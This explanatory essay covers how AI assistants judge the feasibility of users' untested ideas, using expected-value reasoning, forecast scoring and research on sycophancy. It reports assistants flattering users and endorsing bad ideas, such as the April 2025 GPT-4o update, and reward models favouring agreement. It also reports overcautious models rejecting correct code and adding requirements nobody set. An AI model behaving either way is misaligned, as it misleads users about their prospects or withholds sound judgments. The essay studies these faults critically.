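# How an AI advisor should judge the feasibility of a user's novel idea

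## What it means to judge whether an idea is feasible

People ask AI assistants (chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude) whether their untested ideas for inventions, businesses or research projects could work. Investors, engineers and grant reviewers have long answered similar questions, and an assistant can go wrong in the same ways, by encouraging a bad idea or talking someone out of a good one.

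A user has noticed that small clinics lose money when patients cancel late. She wants to build software that texts people on the waiting list and gives the free slot to whoever accepts first. She can program a little and has $40,000 in savings. She describes all this and asks, "Will this work?"

She has asked at least four questions at once. Is such software possible? Can she build it with her skills and savings? Will small clinics want it? And if they do, will the result be worth what she put in?

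The published evidence is much stronger on some of these questions than on others. The problem exists, at least in large centers. *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* (Ganeshan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how late cancellations and missed visits leave gaps in doctors' schedules while other patients wait. The software is also possible, because *Patient-Centric Scheduling With the Implementation of Health Information Technology* (Chung, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) studied a large health system that already sent patients offers of earlier appointments by email or text. By 2025 most big American systems seem to have had something similar. *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling* (Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel, 2026) reports that 90 of the 127 systems in one national group used an automated waitlist, and that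 the median system filled 25% of the slots its software offered. Ten of the best performers filled a median of 38.8%.

The survey by Woodcock and colleagues does not show whether this user can sell the software to small clinics, because the systems surveyed were academic medical centers, children's hospitals and cancer centers, and the interviews did not cover cost. The managers interviewed had trouble with insurers that wanted to approve a visit before it was rescheduled, linked appointments that the software could not move together, and departments that preferred to control their own calendars. One manager said that the first launch "crashed and burned" because nobody had trained the staff or won them over. A two-doctor practice might avoid most of these problems, but its receptionist might already fill the gaps by phone and see no reason to pay for software.

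### Feasibility, novelty and value

From here on, feasibility covers the first two of her questions: whether an idea can work at all, and whether this person can make it work with the means they have. An idea is novel if nobody has done it before, and valuable if the result would be worth having for her and the people she hopes will use it. Her idea is clearly possible and not new. Its value depends on whether clinics would want it, and nobody has asked them.

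People who evaluate ideas for a living tend to score feasibility separately from other qualities. In *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), which tests a system for generating research ideas, judges give each idea separate marks out of ten for novelty, significance, feasibility, expected effectiveness and how well earlier work supports its claims. To mark feasibility, they ask whether existing technology is enough, whether there are technical bottlenecks, whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether someone could design a concrete experiment. Whether the idea would beat existing methods counts towards expected effectiveness, so an idea can score well on feasibility and badly on effectiveness, or the reverse.

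Novel ideas often seem less feasible. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), experts tended to give more novel research proposals lower ratings for feasibility. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) found a strong negative relationship between originality and feasibility in product ideas from people and language models. One of the most original human ideas was a desk that smells of vinegar and oozes juice when squeezed. Someone could probably build it, but it lacks value because nobody needs it. The same paper warns against dismissing everything that looks impractical, because people judge feasibility by the solutions they can currently imagine, and their judgment can change quickly once somebody finds a workable approach. An idea's strangeness is therefore only weak evidence against it, and an advisor does better to look for the specific obstacle that would stop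 it.

Any assessment made before the work starts also involves a good deal of guessing. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviews of written research ideas with reviews of the same ideas after researchers had carried them out. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas often assumed the method would be effective. Those who saw the finished projects had results to look at, paid more attention to experimental rigor, and found weaknesses that the earlier reviews had missed. An advisor judging an untested idea is in the same position as the first group, so its judgment is a forecast even when it sounds definite.

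### Two kinds of mistake

An AI advisor gives a false endorsement when it tells a user that an idea is promising despite available evidence that it is not. The user loses savings and months of work, and relatives or early customers who trusted the plan are also harmed. The loss is at least visible, because the money eventually runs out and the user learns that the advice was poor.

A false dismissal is advice to drop or doubt an idea that is worth trying on the available evidence. Here the user, and the clinics and patients who would have used her software, lose whatever they would have gained from it. Hardly anyone discovers the mistake, because the user keeps her job and never learns what trying the idea would have led to.

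Professional investors make this second kind of mistake too, and a few admit it. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) recounts how a partner at Bessemer, a venture capital firm, declined to meet Google's two founders. Sequoia, a rival firm, invested $12.5 million in 1999 and by 2005 held a stake worth over $4 billion. Google still got its money because other investors said yes, but someone who consults a single AI assistant may not get a second opinion.

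Both definitions depend on the evidence available at the time, so the outcome alone does not show that the advisor judged wrongly. In 1999 Yahoo and AltaVista dominated a crowded search market, and a sensible person could have passed on a new search engine run by two students. Likewise, an advisor who gives an idea about a 30% chance of working and recommends a small trial has not made a false endorsement if the trial fails.

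### When an unlikely idea deserves a try

The basic rule fits on one line. An idea is worth trying if

chance of success × gain if it succeeds > cost of trying.

"Success" has to include everything that must go right. In the clinic case, she must finish the software and enough clinics must pay for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the attempt would use up her $40,000 and success would bring in $200,000 before subtracting that cost. She breaks even at a 20% chance of success, since 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000. If her real chance is 10%, the expected gain is only $20,000, so she should not spend her savings on it.

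She does not have to spend the whole sum at once, so it would be a mistake to tell her to forget the idea at this point. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Now add an experiment that comes out well one time in ten. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of 0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890. After a bad result, the investor abandons the project. Although the project will still fail 99 times in 100, the experiment is worth running if it costs less than a tenth of $890, or $89.

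The clinic user could run the waitlist by hand for a month at one practice, using a spreadsheet and her own phone, for perhaps $1,000. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the trial goes well enough for the practice to offer to pay. Her chance of success would then rise to 50%, and otherwise it would fall to zero. The overall chance is still 10%. But after a good month the full project is worth 0.5 × $200,000 − $40,000 = $60,000, and a one-in-five chance of that is worth $12,000, far more than the trial costs. She should run it, even though she will probably stop afterwards.

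A test is useful only if its result could change what she does. Asking friends whether they like the idea would not help, because the estimate would stay at about 10% whatever they said. Some ideas can't be tested cheaply. Kerr and colleagues give the example of renewable energy production, where investors had to pay for large plants before they could learn whether the technology and the economics would work. They also consider non-financial burdens, such as the stigma of failure, which can put people off a test that costs little money.

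Another problem is that the rule averages over many attempts, while the user may get only one. If losing $40,000 would mean losing her house, the harm to her is greater than the dollar amount reflects, and she needs better odds than 20%.

### Where the probability comes from, and how to grade it

Judging feasibility usually starts with similar cases. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the idea for their success rate to be informative, and the base rate is the share of those cases that succeeded. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That number presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation, and doctors who sorted their patients differently could have given her a different one. The clinic idea has the same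 difficulty because it belongs to several classes, including software startups, products sold to small medical practices and projects by a single part-time programmer, which may have different base rates.

An advisor that states probabilities can be graded on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination, once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if the advisor is well calibrated, about one in five of the ideas it gives a 20% chance will succeed. Discrimination is how well the advisor ranks ideas that succeed above ideas that fail, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate.

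The rule for trying ideas depends on calibrated probabilities. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each stated level, no other cut-off gives a smaller total loss over the whole run of days. The user's 20% break-even point works the same way, so its usefulness depends on how well calibrated her probabilities are.

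The Brier score combines the two qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Here are three invented forecasts, scored by hand.

| Idea | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic waitlist software | 0.3 | Failed (0) | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Online shop for used lab equipment | 0.8 | Succeeded (1) | 0.2² = 0.04 |
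| Bicycle lock with a solar alarm | 0.6 | Failed (0) | 0.6² = 0.36 |

The squared differences add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Most of that comes from the bicycle lock, where the advisor's estimate was on the wrong side of 50%. If the advisor had said 90%, that idea alone would have added 0.81 to the sum.

Brier, the meteorologist who devised the score, wanted one that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He was right, because if the true chance is p and the advisor states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. An advisor that rounds up to please the user or down to look tough-minded worsens its expected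 score.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas succeed. An advisor that gives every idea a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the users who should go ahead from those who shouldn't. A second advisor gives 20 of the ideas a 60% chance, and 12 of them succeed. It gives the other 80 a 10% chance, and 8 of them succeed. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the first (lower is better).

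Suppose each user's idea, like the clinic user's, costs $40,000 to try and returns $200,000 if it succeeds. The first advisor puts every idea exactly at break-even. If all 100 users go ahead, they spend $4 million and get back $4 million. If only the second advisor's 20 favorites go ahead, they spend $800,000 and get back $2.4 million. But eight of the 80 ideas that the second advisor rated unlikely to succeed would also have succeeded, and cheap tests are the best hope of finding them.

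Statisticians often measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia* uses it to check how well a model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The advisor that always gives 20% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as flipping a coin, while the other has an AUC of 0.75.

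A calibration check can rank a less useful forecaster higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated but far more useful. The second forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

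A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score that the base rate alone would earn on the same ideas. An advisor that always states the correct base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half of all ideas succeed and 0.0475 when one in twenty does. The second score is better only because success is rarer, and neither requires any skill at telling which ideas will succeed.

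Real forecasters can find it very hard to tell ideas that will succeed from ideas that will fail. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave companies when the firm first invested in them. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1. The firm had already chosen to back these companies, so the correlation doesn't measure any skill the partners had in rejecting others.

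### Why an assistant might lean towards yes

None of this grading happens in an ordinary conversation, and the way developers train assistants may push them towards agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a model already trained on a large body of data, trains it further on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers, rates them, and adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. This is preference training when the ratings reflect what human or AI raters prefer. Because people sometimes prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one, the result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

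In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested publicly available reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user. These models learn to predict raters' preferences and then do the rating. On roughly 30–40% of prompts in which a user had suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the reward models gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with the user than to replies that corrected the mistake. Encouraging replies may win even more easily when the user's idea is untested, because a rater has no known answer to check them against.

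## Whether assistants praise or dismiss untested ideas

Assistants tend to err towards praise, and the clearest example, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, involved users' own ideas. They also reject good options, but the evidence comes from related tasks, such as managing a simulated company and reviewing finished code. None of these studies compared an assistant's verdicts on untested ideas with the ideas' real prospects. They show what can bias an assistant's answer, but not how often this happens when someone asks about an invention or a business.

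### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the chatbot started praising virtually any idea users brought to it, including destructive and delusional ones. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that it found ways to tell people they were right about risky business ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

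OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained that the ratings used in training combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

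Before OpenAI released the update, it did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one among real users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

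The episode shows that a very widely used assistant can praise ideas almost regardless of their quality. How often this happened is unknown, because the reports rest on examples that users chose to share, probably the most absurd ones. The A/B test may offer a more useful lesson. People liked an encouraging answer when they had just received it, before they could know whether their idea would fail, so asking users whether they are satisfied will miss most false endorsements.

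### How much praise is too much

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back models that failed them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) still found excessive praise in all four of the later models it tested, which came from different companies. Its measure, SyPr, accounts for who is being praised and for what. It is reasonable to congratulate a small child on adding 5 and 5, for example, but a mathematics professor would find the same praise odd.

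To compute the score, a language model first goes through a reply sentence by sentence. It picks out praise for the user, for the user's effort or for the result, and gives each instance a strength between 0 and 1. These add up to the observed praise, P. A formula then estimates how much praise the user has earned:

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

V is the quality of what the user wrote and E is the quality one would expect from such a person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so even brilliant work earns limited praise. The researchers fitted the constants α, β₀ and β₁ to their own judgments of GPT-5.4 and Claude replies. The excess is P − W, or zero if W is larger. SyPr adds up the excesses for the three kinds of praise, each multiplied by a weight.

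This example covers one kind of praise and uses the invented constants α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 4. An engineer (E = 0.95) gets an easy sum right (V = 1). The difference V − E is 0.05, so she has earned praise of strength 2 × σ(−1.8), or about 0.28. If the reply contains praise of strength 1, the excess is about 0.72. A young child (E = 0.2) who solves the same sum has earned about 1.54, so the same reply is not excessive.

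The researchers ran each test twice, once with the user's statement alone and once with "What do you think?" added at the end. The table gives the share of replies with excessive praise.

| Model | Overall | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

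For three of the models, the overall rate is the average of the other two columns. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's overall rate would be about 11%, so the paper's 15.1% may be a mistake. Either way, every model gave excessive praise more often when asked the question a person would naturally ask about an idea.

The subject made a much bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Chemistry questions have right answers that a model can learn, while moral arguments don't. The clinic idea raises questions of both kinds. Whether software can text people on a waiting list is closer to chemistry, and whether small clinics would pay for it is closer to moral reasoning. Praise is therefore probably least reliable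 on whether clinics would pay, which is also the part most in doubt.

The models mostly over-praised insight, describing ordinary contributions as unusually original or nuanced. People with new ideas hope to hear this kind of praise. When a user offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

Praise also depended little on how much the user had earned. The researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by earned praise. Average earned praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, about 200 times as much, while the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model gave the weakest contributions too much praise and the best ones too little. However, high earned-praise scores are a poor guide to what the best work deserved, because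 SyPr counts too little praise as zero and the researchers fitted their formula to judgments about excess.

What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about SyPr judged some of the same replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the researchers. The exact percentages are therefore imprecise, but differences in taste are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between moral reasoning and chemistry.

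SyPr tested short answers and statements, not plans or inventions. Praise also differs from endorsement, since an assistant can call an idea creative and then explain why it won't work. LaMontagne describes an unfinished project at MIT that separates "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and a reassuring tone, from "numerical" sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards what the user believes. Calling the clinic user thoughtful does little harm, but if the assistant raises its estimate of her chance of success from 10% to 40% because she sounds hopeful, she may spend $40,000 that she should have kept.

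### Approval of what people do

In a better-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured approval instead of praise. They gave 11 models questions about personal and social situations and recorded how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. One user had left trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers were testing judgments of conduct, so the study has no direct bearing on feasibility.

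The paper's headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On general advice questions, humans approved 39% of the time and the models' figure was "48% higher", meaning 48 percentage points. The paper labels its bars with the distance from the human figure, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the 11 models as ranging from 38 to 55 points above it. The models therefore approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans. A relative increase of 48% would have put them at only about 58%.

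The paper doesn't explain how the 49% was calculated, but it is probably an average of three results, which are more informative separately. The first is the 48 points for advice questions. The second is 51% approval for Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human figure is 0% by design. The third is 47% approval for descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, with no human figure for comparison.

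The 87% also excludes replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, or 29%. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. The same could easily happen with ideas. A user who asks whether a business will work and gets a helpful list of first steps may well take the list as a yes, even though the assistant has given no verdict.

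Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people. Participants who received approving replies about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, and they rated those replies as better. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on their judgment. A neutral tone is therefore unlikely to protect a user from a bad endorsement.

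These results don't combine into one score for how sycophantic a model is. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviors. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least on a test of validation in personal advice. Of the 70 papers, 44 studied open agreement with factual or logical errors and only 12 studied open praise for the user's abilities, character or work, so a model that does well on the common tests could still flatter inventors.

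### Growing more confident without learning anything

An assistant can also mislead someone without flattery, by supplying true information that all fits their hunch. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this by asking 557 people to find the hidden rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules such as "goes up by two", and a set like 8-10-12 fits both.

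Different groups used chatbots with different instructions.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm every guess. They rarely found the rule and became slightly more confident. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of people found the rule. This group did no worse than users of the ordinary chatbot, so the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples probably mattered more than its tone.

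Even a perfectly logical person can fall into this trap. Suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sets of numbers, the broad rule allows those 10 and 90 others, and someone thinks the two rules are equally likely. A set that fits both rules has a 1 in 10 chance of turning up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so seeing it multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by ten. The person should be 91% sure of the narrow rule after one such example and 99% sure after two.

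That reasoning is correct if the examples come at random from whatever the true rule allows. If the chatbot picks them to match the guess, they would look the same whichever rule was true, so they are no evidence of which one is. Random examples would have exposed the mistake quickly, because 90 of the 100 sets that fit the broad rule break the narrow one. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people offer guesses in proportion to how likely they think them, examples chosen to match those guesses leave the average belief across many people unchanged, while each person tends to become more certain.

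The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about advice. It took about five minutes, nothing important depended on the answer, and nobody was defending an idea they cared about. The researchers had not planned the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the random examples in advance. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the difference in confidence may partly reflect who gave a rating. Most people given random examples still failed to find the rule.

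Still, the mechanism easily applies to ideas. Suppose the clinic user asks for examples of scheduling software that small practices have bought, and the assistant finds three. All three may be real, but it would probably have found three even if most similar products had failed.

### When models turn down good options

An assistant can dismiss an idea without rejecting it outright, for example by hedging about an open research question until the user loses interest. Outright rejection is easier to measure, and two studies have found it in tasks that resemble judging ideas.

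Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, put 34 language models in charge of a fictional battery company from a business school exercise. The company earns about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from a new technology, supercapacitors. Each simulated year, for up to eight years, the model sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. Supercapacitors need several years of research before many customers want them, and then their sales can grow very fast. Managers who move to supercapacitors too early run out of money, and those who keep losing money or badly miss their sales forecasts are fired.

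Some models had already learned how to win the exercise from published teaching materials, so the researchers renamed the company and its products and rewrote the briefing. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. The leading models from later in 2025, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students. GPT-5 made good profits but neglected the new technology, and in one run it stopped the research completely because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

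This looks like the reasoning behind many false dismissals, since it judges the idea by its present weakness and ignores what it could become. However, GPT-5 was dividing a budget rather than assessing an idea someone had brought to it, and its instructions didn't say whether to aim for profit or growth. A third of the score came directly from the new technology's final revenue, which penalizes a manager who reasonably chose profit. The students were also taking a course on this kind of problem. The new technology in the exercise is a good investment for anyone who times it well, but many real ones never pay off, so the same caution might do better outside the simulation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

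Code review gives firmer evidence because each program is either right or wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program did what the task required. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted only 2.4% of the faulty ones. On a larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs.

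The model's explanations were often made up. In 48.2% of the mistaken rejections, it reported a logic error, often without giving an example that would prove it. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. An assistant could likewise add a requirement to the clinic user's idea by objecting that her software can't handle insurers' approvals, which matter to large hospitals but perhaps not to the two-doctor practices she has in mind. The comparison is limited because an untested idea usually has no written requirement to check it against, as a finished program does.

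### What happens when a user asks for criticism

Someone who distrusts an assistant's praise might ask it to be harsh. Jin and Chen's experiment suggests that this can replace one mistake with another, though none of the three prompts they compared told the models to be critical. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked the model to explain what was wrong and fix the program if the answer was no. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs on the set of 164 tasks.

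| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected the four faulty programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Its wrong verdicts rose from 47 to 120 out of 328. That might be a good trade for software that controls an aircraft, but for a person deciding whether an idea deserves a $1,000 trial, it would mean losing many good ideas to avoid a few bad ones.

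The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o had not yet written any reasons when it rejected a program. The request for faults alone probably changed the verdict. Not every model showed this effect. When Mistral Small had to explain its answer, it rejected slightly fewer correct programs and accepted 14.6% of the faulty ones, up from 6.7%.

One chatbot in the number puzzle gave more direct criticism, as it was instructed to contradict each guess. Its users found the rule more often than users of the ordinary chatbot (14.1% versus 5.9%), though the difference was barely statistically significant. But people who saw random examples did about twice as well as those whose chatbot contradicted them. This may be because a contradiction is still a response to the guess. A person who believes the rule is "goes up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 may switch to "goes up in equal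 steps", which is also wrong.

For someone with an idea, the equivalent of random examples is information that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as a list of everyone who has tried something similar, including those who failed. The clinic user would probably learn more from asking for such a list than from asking for harsh criticism of her plan.

### Whether both mistakes have the same cause

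Perhaps assistants both praise and dismiss untested ideas because they follow cues in the user's wording and pay too little attention to the merits. They might encourage a user who describes an idea hopefully and find faults when asked for them. If so, rewording the question should change the verdict even when the idea stays the same.

In several of the experiments, changing the prompt made the model's judgment worse. Adding "What do you think?" to the same statement roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise. Asking GPT-4o to explain and fix a program nearly tripled its rejections of correct code. GPT-4o, perhaps in a different version, was also the model behind the April 2025 episode of excessive praise, so the same model family has erred badly both by overpraising and by wrongly rejecting. In the battery simulation, Allen and McDonald added instructions that emphasized the new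 technology. o3-mini, which had previously done excellently, then spent so much on the technology that the core business collapsed and it was fired before the simulation was due to end.

But the same change in instructions also produced the best evidence against a single cause. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had neglected the new technology under neutral instructions. If they were mainly following cues, an explicit push towards it should have changed their behavior a great deal. Their scores improved only marginally, and they still did worse than smaller models had done without it. This may point to a lasting preference for the established business, though a score measures behavior only indirectly. Allen and McDonald read the small gain as a sign that these models could shift their focus, and suggest that the models follow explicit instructions too literally.

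The code reviewers were also biased. Even when the prompt asked only for a yes or no, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Shapira and colleagues measured a tendency of reward models to favor agreement, which could explain why assistants praise too much, but not why they reject correct work when the prompt doesn't ask for faults.

Assistants also respond to the merits of what they judge. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted 74% of the correct programs and 2% of the faulty ones, so it distinguished them well despite being strict. Excessive praise almost disappeared in chemistry. Wording probably has the most influence where the facts don't settle the answer, as with the clinics' willingness to pay. This is an inference, because each study used different models and tasks, and none varied both the quality of an idea and the way the user described it.

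A user can check whether the wording affects the verdict by describing the idea in two separate conversations, once as her own and once as a stranger's proposal that she is inclined to reject. If the verdict changes, it came from the wording, and she can ignore both answers. A verdict that stays the same could still be wrong, since GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs with each of the three prompts.

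## Finding the claim and checking whether anything rules it out

An assistant should first work out what the idea claims, because the user's wording can change the assistant's verdict. It can then look for a fact that would rule the claim out, which often takes a few minutes and requires no forecasting.

1. Restate the idea as a claim that a test could show to be false.
2. List the key assumptions, the claims it depends on, so that the idea fails if any one of them is false.
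3. Ask the user only for missing facts that could change the verdict.
4. Check the assumption most likely to fail.

Suppose a user says, "I want to make a water bottle that fills itself from the air." Nobody could show this to be false, because any cold bottle collects some dew. A testable version is that a bottle with its own small solar panel collects half a liter of drinking water in an hour on a warm, humid day. The assistant should show the user this version, since he may have meant something easier, such as filling the bottle overnight.

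The claim depends on at least five key assumptions: that enough moist air can pass through the bottle, that the bottle can get rid of the heat that condensing water gives off, that the panel can power the process, that the water is safe to drink, and that hikers will pay for it. An advisor can find such assumptions by imagining that the project has failed and writing down the likely reasons. This helps because inventors tend to talk about the parts they have already solved.

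Before asking a question, the assistant can imagine the plausible answers, and it should skip the question if they all lead to the same verdict. It doesn't need to know the bottle's color, but it should ask about the power source, because a wall socket and a small solar panel lead to opposite verdicts. If the user hasn't chosen a power source, the assistant can give a verdict for each option.

The fourth step needs a small correction when some checks take much longer than others. Suppose the clinic user needs one hour to find out whether the law lets her text patients, with a 10% chance that the answer ends the project, and ten hours to call clinics and find out whether they would pay, with a 60% chance of ending it. She can expect to spend 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 hours if she calls first, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 hours if she looks up the law first. In general, she should divide each assumption's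 chance of failing by the time it takes to check, and start with the highest result. The bottle's power supply comes first because it looks doubtful and checking it takes only some arithmetic.

### Four things "impossible" can mean

When people call an idea impossible, they may mean any of four things, and each leaves the user with something different to do.

| Verdict | Example | What could change it |
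|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by a law of nature or a theorem | An engine that puts out more energy than it takes in | A mistake in the argument, or a different claim |
| Not known how to do | A commercial fusion power plant | A discovery |
| Too expensive | Making a city household's water from air | Cheaper parts, or a customer with no good alternative |
| Not permitted by law | Texting patients without a consent that the law requires | Getting consent, or a change in the law |

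Only the first verdict justifies telling someone to stop for good, and that verdict applies only to the claim as stated. An assistant that says "impossible" when it means "you would need a license" wrongly dismisses the idea.

### The bottle, with numbers

Water vapor gives off heat when it condenses, and condensation stops unless the bottle gets rid of that heat. At everyday temperatures, condensation releases about 2.44 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of water, so half a liter, which weighs half a kilogram, releases about 1.22 MJ. Over an hour (3,600 seconds), that is about 340 watts. One poster in Metabunk's *Fontus*, a forum thread about a real bottle of this kind, uses 2.26 MJ per kilogram, the value at the boiling point. That would give 314 watts, which makes no practical difference.

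Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. A solar panel 22 centimeters on each side that converts a fifth of this into electricity supplies about 10 watts, and it would barely fit on a bottle.

It is tempting to compare 340 with 10 and say that physics forbids the bottle. But 340 watts is the heat the bottle must move, and a cooler can move more heat than the electricity it uses, as refrigerators do. Physics sets a lower limit on the work. For a perfect machine that takes only a little of the moisture from a large amount of air, the least work per kilogram of water is

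(R × T / M) × ln(1/h).

R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, M is the mass of a mole of water (0.018 kilograms) and h is the relative humidity as a fraction. In saturated air, h is 1 and the least work is zero. *Atmospheric water harvesting*, a comparison of methods for getting water from air, also gives zero for saturated air, and finds that in very dry air the least work can be 250 times that for desalinating seawater.

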